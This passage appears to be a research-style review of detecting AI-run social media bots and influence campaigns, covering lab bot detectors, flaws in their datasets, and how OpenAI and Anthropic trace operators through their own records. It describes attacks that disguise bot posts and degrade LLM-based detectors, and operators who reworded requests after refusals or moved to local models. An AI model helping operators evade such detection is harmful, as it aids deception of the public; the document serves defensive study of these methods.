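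A shared writing style is also weak evidence that accounts are connected. If 50 accounts all write like ChatGPT, they may belong to one operator, 50 separate operators, or 50 ordinary users who have ChatGPT correct their writing. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review each case before a platform punishes an account.

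## Laboratory tests of bot detectors on accounts run by language models

Because honest users also post machine-written text, bot detectors examine profiles, habits and connections to other accounts as well as text. In laboratory tests, the best detectors classify about 98% of accounts correctly, but much of that accuracy may come from how researchers assembled their datasets of bots and humans.

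### Three families of detector

Feature-based detectors describe each account by a list of measurements, such as its age, its follower count, how often it posts and which words it uses. Researchers train the detector on accounts they have already labelled as bots or humans, and it finds the combination of measurements that best separates the two. Botometer, which missed nearly all the fox8 accounts, is a feature-based detector.

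Network-based detectors also use follows and replies. Most rely on a graph neural network, which repeatedly mixes each account's measurements with those of its neighbours. In simplified form, one round replaces an account's list of numbers h with

h′ = f(A·h + B·m)

where m is the average of the neighbours' lists, A and B are weights learned from labelled accounts, and f is a simple fixed function. After two rounds, the list also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. A bot with a convincing profile may still stand out because most of its connections are to other bots.

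Group-based detectors look for accounts that act alike, and they need no labelled examples. Suppose one account has shared a different links, another has shared b, and c of these are the same. A common measure of their similarity is

c / √(a × b)

Two accounts that each shared 20 links, 15 of them the same, have a similarity score of 0.75. The investigator connects all pairs above some threshold and examines the resulting clusters. Yang and Menczer note that such methods can be very precise in a particular case but tend to work poorly in others, because each study defines similarity differently. Laboratory studies of language-model bots have mostly tested feature-based and network-based detectors.

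### Early tests in 2023 and 2024

*Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023) studied Chirper, a social network on which ChatGPT ran every account. People could only write a description of a character, and the model decided what to post and whom to follow. The researchers collected the records of about 32,000 accounts between April and June 2023 and tried two feature-based detectors on them. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.757 and 0.855 on ordinary Twitter bots and were lower by 0.049 and 0.028 on Chirper's bots.

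Those small declines are weak evidence that older detectors could detect the new bots. The human accounts came from TwiBot-20, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, so any difference between Twitter and Chirper could have helped the detectors tell humans from bots. Li and colleagues could not test network-based detectors, because Chirper had no human accounts for the bots to interact with.

They did find two habits that might help identify such bots. In 58% of Chirper posts, at least one keyword also appeared in the account's description of itself, compared with 10% for humans and 33% for older bots. Chirper's bots also barely reacted to news. When the Wagner group mutinied in Russia in June 2023, daily tweets about Russia rose from about 0.5 million to nearly 3.5 million, while Chirper stayed at around 110 posts a day. An operator can avoid the second habit by feeding the model current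 posts, as Green Cicada's system did.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, used language models both to detect bots and to disguise them. For detection, they tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts and combined the votes of five versions, each given a different mix of profile data, posts and connections. On TwiBot-22, a later Twitter collection, the combined detector achieved an F1 of 0.792, compared with 0.726 for the best earlier detector. On TwiBot-20, versions given an account's connections were right 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the profile alone and 77% for posts alone.

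To disguise the bots, language models rewrote their posts and suggested changes to which accounts the bots followed. The worst-affected detector, a graph neural network called BotRGCN, fell from an F1 of 0.766 to 0.539, a relative loss of 29.6%. The tuned ChatGPT group fell only from 0.915 to 0.869 at worst. However, the bots were older accounts whose records Feng and colleagues had edited. No language model had run these accounts, and no one posted the new text on Twitter to see how people or the platform would respond.

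### BotSim's simulated Reddit

For *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) built bots that a language model controlled from the start. They collected posts and comments by 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums, then added 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers instructed the bots to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and to hide it among posts on other news. They also matched the bots' activity statistics to those of real users.

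Eleven detectors were trained and tested on the BotSim-24 dataset. Detectors that used only numerical profile data were 71% to 78% accurate. The one that used only text was 51% accurate, whereas labelling every account human would have been 66% accurate. The network-based detectors were 73% to 90% accurate, and BotRGCN did best.

BotRGCN's lead was partly due to a flaw in the simulation. Qiao and colleagues had collected the human comments beforehand, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot. Any account that a human had answered was therefore human, and a network-based detector could exploit this. To test the effect, the researchers reversed the direction of randomly chosen connections. As the share of reversed connections grew, the performance of two leading detectors first fell and then recovered. Real data may have a milder form of this pattern. In three older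 Twitter datasets, interactions from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the connections.

### TRACE-Bot and the features that mattered

*TRACE-Bot*, from April 2026, combines evidence from an account's profile, behaviour and tweet text. It uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to turn the words in the profile into numbers, and adds the profile's counts and settings. To describe behaviour, it writes the account's history as a string of letters for original posts, retweets and replies, then measures how far a compression program can shrink the string, since a repetitive history shrinks more. Two text detectors score every tweet, and the classifier receives summaries of these scores, such as the average and the highest, but not the tweets' words.

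TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of the fox8 test accounts correctly and 97.5% of those from BotSim-24. It made seven mistakes on the 456 fox8 test accounts, while the runner-up among the 13 rival systems made nine. UnDBot, which sorts accounts without labelled examples, classified nearly every fox8 account as a bot, including about 96% of the human ones. The comparison did not include a search for the shared websites and mutual replies that had linked the botnet's accounts.

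The paper also reports what happened when its authors removed each kind of evidence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Evidence used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, behaviour and tweet scores | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Profile and behaviour | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Profile and tweet scores | 0.974 | 0.946 |
| Behaviour and tweet scores | 0.927 | 0.785 |
| Profile only | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Behaviour only | 0.874 | 0.447 |
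| Tweet scores only | 0.835 | 0.795 |

The profile alone worked as well as TRACE-Bot's combination of signals on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, although the paper attributes the detector's reliability to that combination. Traces of machine writing in the tweets added almost nothing.

The profile result for BotSim-24 is surprising because Qiao and colleagues' profile-based detectors were at most 78% accurate on the same dataset. The likely reason for the difference is that their detectors used ten numerical measurements, while TRACE-Bot also used names and self-descriptions, which people had written for the human accounts and a model had written for the bots. If so, TRACE-Bot detected the bots from machine-written text in their profiles, and an operator could easily write those profiles by hand.

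The two studies also report different accuracies for BotRGCN: 90% in Qiao and colleagues' test, but only 57% to 69% for the three versions in the TRACE-Bot comparison. Differences in set-up can evidently change a detector's accuracy by more than the gaps between detectors that such papers report.

### Could a detector simply learn the refusal phrase?

Every fox8 account had posted "as an AI language model", and the human tweets in the dataset all predate ChatGPT. A detector that learned only this phrase would therefore flag no humans and would miss only bots whose tweets containing it were not collected. If it missed 10% of the bots, its F1 would be 0.95, well above the 0.84 that Yang and Menczer achieved with OpenAI's text classifier. The same detector would find no bots in a botnet whose operator filtered out the phrase.

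The remedy is to delete the 1,205 leaked tweets before training and testing. Yang and Menczer do not report this step in their own test. TRACE-Bot does not report it either, nor do Trokhymovych and colleagues, who tested their text detectors on fox8.

The damage depends on how a detector uses the text. It could be severe for a detector that reads all of an account's tweets together, since a single phrase would be enough to identify the account as a bot. Averaging the scores of individual tweets limits the damage. In Yang and Menczer's test, if an account had 80 usable tweets and an average score of 57.7, deleting one leaked tweet with a score near 100 would lower that average by only about half a point. The gap between bots and humans was nine points, so the leaks explain little of it. The effect on Trokhymovych and colleagues' results for single posts must also be tiny, because leaks make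 up only 0.8% of the bots' posts.

The refusal phrase cannot explain TRACE-Bot's success. TRACE-Bot could have detected leaks of the phrase through its record of each account's highest tweet score, but it made only two more mistakes on fox8 without any tweet scores.

Even without the leaked posts, fox8 would not be a representative sample, because the rest came from one careless operator using an early version of ChatGPT.

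### Other shortcuts in the data

A detector could also do well on this dataset just by recognising crypto promoters, because many of the fox8 bots' profile descriptions mention cryptocurrency. The example bot in the TRACE-Bot paper had "BTC" in its display name and a description full of cryptocurrency hashtags.

TRACE-Bot might even do well by separating older records from newer ones. It uses the time zone listed in a profile, but Twitter stopped giving developers that information in 2018. If the older human records still contain time zones, a blank field would mark an account as a recent addition, and all the recent additions are bots. The published results do not show whether TRACE-Bot used this clue. Removing the field, or testing TRACE-Bot on human accounts from 2023, could show whether it did.

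Earlier bot datasets had similar problems. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that simple decision rules did nearly as well as the most advanced detectors on widely used Twitter datasets. Such rules could also identify which dataset a bot came from. The paper argues that these datasets are much simpler than the real problem, so detectors will score lower when used on a platform. The paper predates fox8, but TRACE-Bot's results fit the pattern, since it reached an F1 of 0.895 with only a tenth of the labelled fox8 training accounts.

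Researchers do not have to find simulated bots by searching for a phrase, so the bots' posts need not contain refusals, though some may. ChatGPT ran Chirper's accounts in the same months as fox8, and Li and colleagues do not mention removing refusals. Qiao and colleagues do not mention removing them either. They instructed their bots to spread disinformation, which GPT-4o-mini might sometimes decline to do. But their software expected each reply to specify an action, so a bare refusal would probably not have become a post. The failure of the text-only detector also suggests that obvious refusals were rare.

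Trokhymovych and colleagues took more care with their training data. They removed the 0.2% of generated messages that contained remnants of the prompt, and replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the person the model was imitating had used them. Links were still about seven times as common in the human messages as in the generated ones. A detector that learned to treat links as a sign of human writing would be at a disadvantage in detecting the fox8 botnet, which was partly meant to promote websites.

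### Language models as detectors under attack

Asking a language model to judge an account avoids the need for a large training set, but it gives operators something new to attack. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, August 2026) tested three small open-weight models on 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20. Each model classified accounts as bot or human from their profile data and tweets. Llama was 91% accurate and Gemma 89%, but Mistral labelled almost every account human and was only 52% accurate.

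Attacks that disguised the bots' posts reduced Gemma's average accuracy to between 57% and 64%, depending on the attack, while Llama stayed above 80%. Attacks on the judging model itself did more damage, cutting Llama's accuracy to as little as 42%. Orenstein and Birman then combined several models and defences into one system, which was about 86% accurate under attack and wrongly flagged about 13% of humans. On a platform where one account in 100 is a bot, only about 6% of the accounts the system flagged would be bots.

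The detectors also got worse without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the original test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen to 85% and Gemma's to 79%. They suggest that model updates may be responsible. Anyone who relies on such a detector would need to retest it regularly on accounts whose status is known, and record the exact model version.

### Tests on unseen botnets

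Most of these studies randomly split one collection of accounts into training and test sets. In the fox8 experiment, TRACE-Bot was trained on about 680 of the bots and tested on others from the same botnet. A harder and more useful test would be to train a detector on known botnets and try it on one that investigators discovered later.

None of these studies ran that test on a real botnet. Trokhymovych and colleagues came closest, because their detectors were not trained on fox8, but the botnet was older than the models that had generated their training data. They warn that detectors that do well on fox8 may do poorly on more advanced bots. Even on this easy target, two detectors trained by other researchers did badly. On single posts, one fell from an AUC of 0.999 on data like its training data to 0.62 on fox8, and the other fell from 0.97 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

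*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) also uses the fox8 botnet to represent newer bots. But it lists fox8 among the 15 datasets used to build its training material, so a good score would show that the detector transfers to new bots only if the researchers had kept all the fox8 accounts out of training. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that in simulations, both text-based and network-based detectors did much worse against bots that built more human-like networks.

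Later botnets differ from fox8 in ways that matter for detection. The Digital Yard Signs accounts posted only replies, whereas fox8 mixed replies with original posts and retweets. The hijacked Australian accounts in the network linked to China had profiles and followers that real people had built over years, so a detector that relies on profiles, as TRACE-Bot does, might classify them as human.

### Using a laboratory score in an investigation

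TRACE-Bot's fox8 result would be useful to an investigator who had confirmed several hundred accounts in a botnet and wanted to find the rest. The detector could rank other accounts by their resemblance to the confirmed ones, and the investigator could then check the top candidates for shared links or mutual replies. It wouldn't matter much if the detector had learned to recognise crypto promoters, as long as the missing accounts promoted crypto too.

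The same score is a poor guide to how well the detector would work across a whole platform. In the fox8 test, TRACE-Bot caught 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged four of 228 humans. If one account in 100 were a bot and the error rates stayed the same, about 36% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Four false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, so allowing for chance, that share could range from roughly 18% to 67%. This range applies only if the platform's bots resemble those in fox8 and its humans resemble Twitter users from before ChatGPT.

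An investigator choosing between detectors should therefore give little weight to a lead of a percentage point or two on fox8. A better trial would use recent human accounts from the same platform and political community as the suspects, and confirmed bots from a botnet that is not in the detector's training data. If the detector uses the text of posts, the investigator should run the trial twice, with and without the leaked refusals.

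## What AI companies see in their own records

The company that runs a model can often check its records to see whether the model wrote an account's posts, whereas a bot detector has to infer this from public evidence. The company's records also include work that users never meant to publish. Since the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published about 20 influence cases based largely on such records.

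### Clues from ordinary use

The language of a prompt is often the simplest clue. In a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, users wrote in Russian, asked for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Readers saw only the English comments, but OpenAI could also see the instruction to hide the writers' origin and treat it as evidence of deception.

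Smaller differences in language can matter too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes users who drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. They typed in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They also worked mostly during mainland business hours, but that was much weaker evidence because Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

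A VPN hides a user's location by routing internet traffic through another country, but using one is weak evidence of bad intent. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and China, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so students and propagandists in Tehran both need a VPN to use Claude.

Some users reveal who they are in their conversations with AI models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes users working for three Iranian propaganda institutions who registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and roles in conversation. OpenAI reports that a few workers in Cambodian scam centres gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

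A provider can also see what users told the model to leave out. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users in China had asked for cartoons about American tariffs that showed Donald Trump but left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had Claude write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and told it not to mention the UAE in either speech. Outsiders learned of a similar rule in the Digital Yard Signs botnet only because the rule leaked into the model's output.

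### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The case that best shows how these records work began in mid-October 2025, when a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and became Japan's first female prime minister later that month.

The user's draft had six parts. Operators would first post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, then pose as foreign residents and email complaints to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and turn attention to American tariffs. Finally, they would spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

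ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the same topics as the draft, except for Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

The status report also named hashtags that the campaign had launched, which OpenAI could then search for. One was Japanese for "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found a small number of posts using it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October onwards. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November they found a second hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel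 had posted versions of the same video under both, which suggests that the operators had corrected their own Japanese.

None of this material appears to have come from OpenAI's models, so a search for ChatGPT's refusal phrases or writing style would have missed it. If the user had not returned, OpenAI would have seen only a plan and not known whether anyone had carried it out.

The match between the status report and the public posts is good evidence because the hashtag was rare and the draft came first. Someone who had only seen the campaign online could have written the status report, but not the plan two weeks earlier. The match does not show that this user personally ran any of the accounts.

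The hashtag also led to older activity by an X account that used it in five tweets on 19 November. The account's only earlier posts were nine replies from January 2025 attacking Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's other prompts had described campaigns against both.

Hardly anyone saw the attacks on Takaichi. By late November no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user said that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

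The user described a much larger effort, called "cyber special operations" in the status reports, with 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams in others. People who write status reports have a reason to impress their superiors, so these figures need caution, while an admission of failure is more believable. According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 (0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

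OpenAI could check a few of the other claims. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. The user also wrote that teams had impersonated dissidents on the social network Bluesky. Investigators found five accounts there that copied the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. They could not test claims about forged court documents or about officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives.

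### What a refusal records

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi, and there is no evidence that it weakened the campaign. The posts reached few people, but so did most of the unit's other posts.

The refusal marked a request that revealed the user's intent, but the request would have been just as revealing, and in the same records, if ChatGPT had complied. A refusal adds a label that can help investigators find one such request among millions. The user also learns from the refusal that the request breaks the rules, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

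OpenAI does not say whether the refusal drew its attention to the account, or when it banned the user. An immediate ban would have prevented the user from submitting the status report that exposed the hashtags. But leaving a suspect's account open lets them get more work done, and ChatGPT did edit some of this user's status reports.

Investigators can learn more from what users do after a refusal than from the refusal itself. According to Anthropic, an operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operators of the Malaysian election platform negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of their dossiers as material for political defamation. Innocent users also reword requests when a model is overcautious,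 so investigators must consider whether the aim was harmful as well as whether the user persisted.

A refusal can also make harmless requests from the same source look suspicious. Much of the data-centre campaign consisted of complaints about electricity prices, which break no rules. But the same group of users asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, and OpenAI reports that its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The group made both kinds of request in Chinese through a VPN, which an American worried about an electricity bill would be unlikely to do.

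Searching for refusals will probably find a smaller share of such requests as models give more partial answers. The users behind the tariff cartoons asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but didn't suggest how to collect the posts. A provider that searched only for refusals could miss this exchange, although the prompt is as revealing as a refused one.

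### Matching generated text to public posts

Once investigators suspect a user, they can search the public web for the text the model wrote. OpenAI did this in a case it named Fish Food, after Rybar, a Russian network whose name means "fisherman". Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user asked for batches of comments in English. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of the accounts declared a connection to Rybar.

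This match is much better evidence that the accounts were linked than a shared writing style is. Whoever distributed the tweets must have had access to this batch, and the accounts could not have copied one another, because each posted a different tweet. The match does not show who controlled the accounts. They also seem to have posted material from other sources, and OpenAI could not establish how the generated text reached them. Rybar's user may have run the accounts or supplied text to independent owners.

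The six tweets also served as a rough natural experiment on reach. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The larger account still got about 0.25 views per follower, compared with 0.07 for the smaller one, so follower counts explain much of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

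OpenAI can match a published article to ChatGPT's output even after light editing. In a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, OpenAI found an article that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version but without the em dashes. In a Russian operation aimed at Africa, someone removed the dashes from an article for a Ghanaian news site and garbled the text. Removing the dashes hid a well-known sign of AI from readers, but OpenAI could still recognise the article from the remaining words. A thorough rewrite would have been much harder to match.

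The matches a company finds between its model's output and published material are only a minimum count of what was published. Anthropic investigated four people who used Claude to produce material for Russian state media. It found one exact match in a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, another in a post by Sputnik Africa on X, and slightly altered headlines at the news agency RIA Novosti. Some of the material was broadcast copy that went on air. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

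A match can also expose work that the model had no part in. OpenAI's August 2026 investigation started from AI-generated social media posts, which led to the supposed research institute's website and its copied articles. One user had asked ChatGPT for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and for summaries in Russian of what the channels posted. Those requests connected the user to the channels even where ChatGPT had not written the posts. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, many more than the institute's accounts.

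### Work that never becomes a post

Investigators can match text only if the operator publishes it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named Dark Clark. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to write campaign material. They appear to have controlled their front organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark.

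Most of the operation's public output would therefore contain no trace of ChatGPT. But Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and that some of this material appeared online. Some of the operation's false claims reached enough people that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. No operation the company had previously disrupted had reached that level.

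The operators' internal reports to their superiors were also the best evidence of what they had done. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that these updates gave information about campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked the operator using its model in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. Neither company's records alone would have shown that Politology was working on both continents and using both companies' models.

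Such paperwork is common. In 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation, Sneer Review, that used ChatGPT for what looked like internal policy documents and performance reviews. The Takaichi user, both groups in the June 2026 report and the Iranian operation in the October report also had ChatGPT write or edit internal reports. A model has little reason to refuse an ordinary office task like tidying up a report, and staff may take less care with documents they don't expect outsiders to see.

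In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial network of over 100 accounts in which Claude wrote for the accounts and also decided what they did. Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas* explains that the operators kept a structured file on each persona, with its past activity and changing political stance, so that the persona stayed consistent across platforms and languages. A decision to like a post leaves no text for a detector to examine, but the provider can have a record of it, and potentially of the same decision for many accounts at once.

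Researchers who study public posts cannot see private messages either. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, copied a real activist's Telegram account. Its operator had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn his style, then hold political conversations with his contacts. Claude's imitation of his writing would also have made those conversations harder to recognise.

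### How investigations start, and where they lead

Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Russian operator linked to Politology |
| About 70 fake news sites | Existing investigations in the region | French advertising agency; clients unknown |
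| Malaysian election platform | Internal detection | Technology company in Istanbul |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Internal detection | Four people working with the outlets |
| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | Internal investigation | Three state propaganda institutions |
| Fake news in rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | One person; no proof of party involvement |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Internal investigation | People working for the exiled opposition's media |
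| Fake grassroots tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One unidentified operator |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigation | UAE government officials |

Anthropic uncovered seven of the nine cases itself. It linked seven, though not the same seven, to a named organisation or government. The company chose which cases to publish, so its usual success rate may be lower.

Providers depend on tips from one another. OpenAI noticed someone return after a ban and alerted Anthropic, which then found the Kenyan operator on Claude. OpenAI's investigation of the Russian operation aimed at Africa started with a lead from Meta. The operation's user sometimes asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini, so Google may have held records of it too.

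Providers can also trace connections from accounts that posted their model's text to accounts that didn't. In June 2026 OpenAI described X accounts that falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified the accounts that posted the tariff cartoons and comments. On one occasion both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently.

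OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably part of the same network. A supplier that rented fake accounts to several clients could produce the same pattern, so the evidence links the accounts more firmly than it links the people who ordered the posts. One of the accounts had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI called this insufficient to establish a connection.

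### Operators who run their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic receive no records from a model that runs on the operator's own computers. In one monthly report, the Takaichi user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, an image-recognition system. OpenAI could not confirm this. The status reports described the use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation as well as for writing posts, and most of it apparently ran locally.

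OpenAI learned of these models only because the user polished the reports with ChatGPT. If the user had used DeepSeek instead, OpenAI would have had little more than the refused plan. The operators could have kept the reports off ChatGPT, but evidently had no rule requiring it.

Other Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI found it ironic that the campaigns in its June 2026 report used American AI to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why they did so. One possible reason is that contractors lacked access to the police's own systems. The operators of the data-centre campaign probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients.

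Providers mainly respond to this problem by sharing evidence. Anthropic publishes or shares indicators such as website addresses and account names, which platforms can use regardless of which model wrote the posts. It also builds detectors based on an operator's habits to recognise the same person under a new account. The operator in Bangladesh had used 29 Claude accounts in turn. But these detectors can't find an operator who moves entirely to local models, because that operator no longer uses Claude.

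### Checking the companies' claims

Outsiders can typically look up the hashtag, the websites and the surviving posts in a case, but they cannot confirm that a particular user asked for a text or that a model refused. An independent source sometimes corroborates part of what outsiders cannot check. In the Central African case, for example, All Eyes on Wagner had investigated the network before Anthropic did, and Anthropic credits it with independently confirming the identities of the people involved.

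The companies also decide what to publish. None of the 18 influence cases in four OpenAI reports from 2026 and Anthropic's September report originated in the United States. Readers can't tell whether the companies found no American operations, found some and withheld them, or judged them less important. Anthropic's list does include operators linked to the UAE, a French company and an Iranian opposition group, so it isn't limited to US adversaries.

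OpenAI had a direct interest in the June 2026 cases. One campaign opposed the data centres that its industry needs, and the other included false claims about OpenAI's own product. A report that ties criticism of data centres to China could help discredit Americans who honestly hold the same view. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that the operation had not created the debate over data centres, that many people on both sides held their views sincerely, and that he saw no signs that the interference had succeeded.

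Both companies deal with uncertainty mainly by stating what they could not confirm. Anthropic labels the view counts from the Malaysian platform as the operators' own figures, and OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of the Takaichi user's claims. These admissions make the reports more credible, but outsiders still cannot check them. An outside researcher with confidential access to the records of banned accounts could verify much more.

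### Reading users' conversations

Providers find these cases by examining what people type into a product that many use for private matters. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One woman who did this work felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". The article is about disturbing conversations in general, but searching for influence operations raises the same problem.

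Because influence operators are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, and that an automated filter flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of all others (invented figures). Among 100 million accounts, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 operators' accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. If employees read every flagged account's conversations, they would intrude on about 111 innocent users for each operator they found.

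A second, independent test would reduce the intrusion. If it flagged half of the operators' accounts and 1% of the innocent ones, employees would have 450 operators' accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones left to read. They would also miss half of the operators that the first filter had caught. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since both might flag a Chinese dissident who uses a VPN and asks for political posts in bulk.

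The companies' published answers deal with only part of this. Anthropic says that it trains automated systems to detect signs of influence work, which should spare employees from reading most conversations. OpenAI says that it aims to disrupt threats without disrupting everyday users' work, which addresses wrongful bans more than privacy. It also blacks out some details in the documents it publishes. OpenAI does not disclose in its February, June and August 2026 reports how many innocent users' conversations its investigators read.

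According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also shared information on both of its October 2026 cases with the relevant authorities. Sharing information is easy to defend when the user works for a foreign propaganda office, but an activist reported by mistake could be put in danger. An Iranian dissident might well use a VPN, a foreign phone number and several pseudonyms, all of which also appear in Anthropic's cases. To tell the dissident from the propagandist, an investigator has to judge whether the user means to deceive the public, and the evidence for that is mostly in the conversations.

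## What platforms and outside investigators relied on

Platforms and outside investigators don't have the prompts that exposed the operations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, so they find networks mainly by comparing accounts. Their published cases show which signals have worked, but not how often each one works.

### What gave the networks away

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, is unusually open about the signals it relied on. It studied more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts drew attention by sharing an AI-generated video of an Israeli air strike on Tehran's Evin Prison in June 2025. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had also studied Digital Yard Signs, identified the first 37 with his team. These accounts posted at the same hours, through X's website instead of its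 more popular phone apps, and used stolen profile pictures and identical strings of hashtags. All were created in 2023, but almost all posted nothing until January 2025.

Citizen Lab also used timing as evidence of who ran the accounts. One account posted the video at 12:05 p.m. Tehran time, while the strikes were apparently still under way. Citizen Lab infers from this that the operators knew of the attack in advance. It thinks an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the accounts.

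Meta found the International Burke Institute network after a tip from OpenAI, according to the August edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The institute is apparently the same Russian front as the supposed research institute in OpenAI's August case. *China-Linked Social Media Network Seeks To Shift COVID Responsibility* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes at least 50 accounts and channels on ten platforms that blamed American laboratories for Covid. The accounts and channels posted the same articles and cartoons, often within hours of each other, and data from one TikTok account showed that its user had set the app to Chinese.

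Investigators don't always say which signal came first. Where they don't, the table gives the main link between the accounts.

| Network | First lead or main link | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fox8 crypto bots, 2023 | Published refusals | Links to the same three websites; mutual replies |
| Pro-Trump accounts on X, 2024 | Similar general look | Published refusals and confessions |
| Pro-Trump reply network, 2024–25 | Account details and posting behaviour | Creation dates; reused pictures; office hours; a leaked error message |
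| Accounts urging revolt in Iran, 2025 | A fake air-strike video | Posting hours; hashtags; creation dates; stolen pictures |
| Iranian accounts posing as Scots, Irish and Latinas, 2026 | Same footage and hashtags | Near-identical timing; location data |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Tip from OpenAI | Links to people in Russia |
| Covid laboratory claims, 2026 | Identical text and images | Chinese-language app setting |
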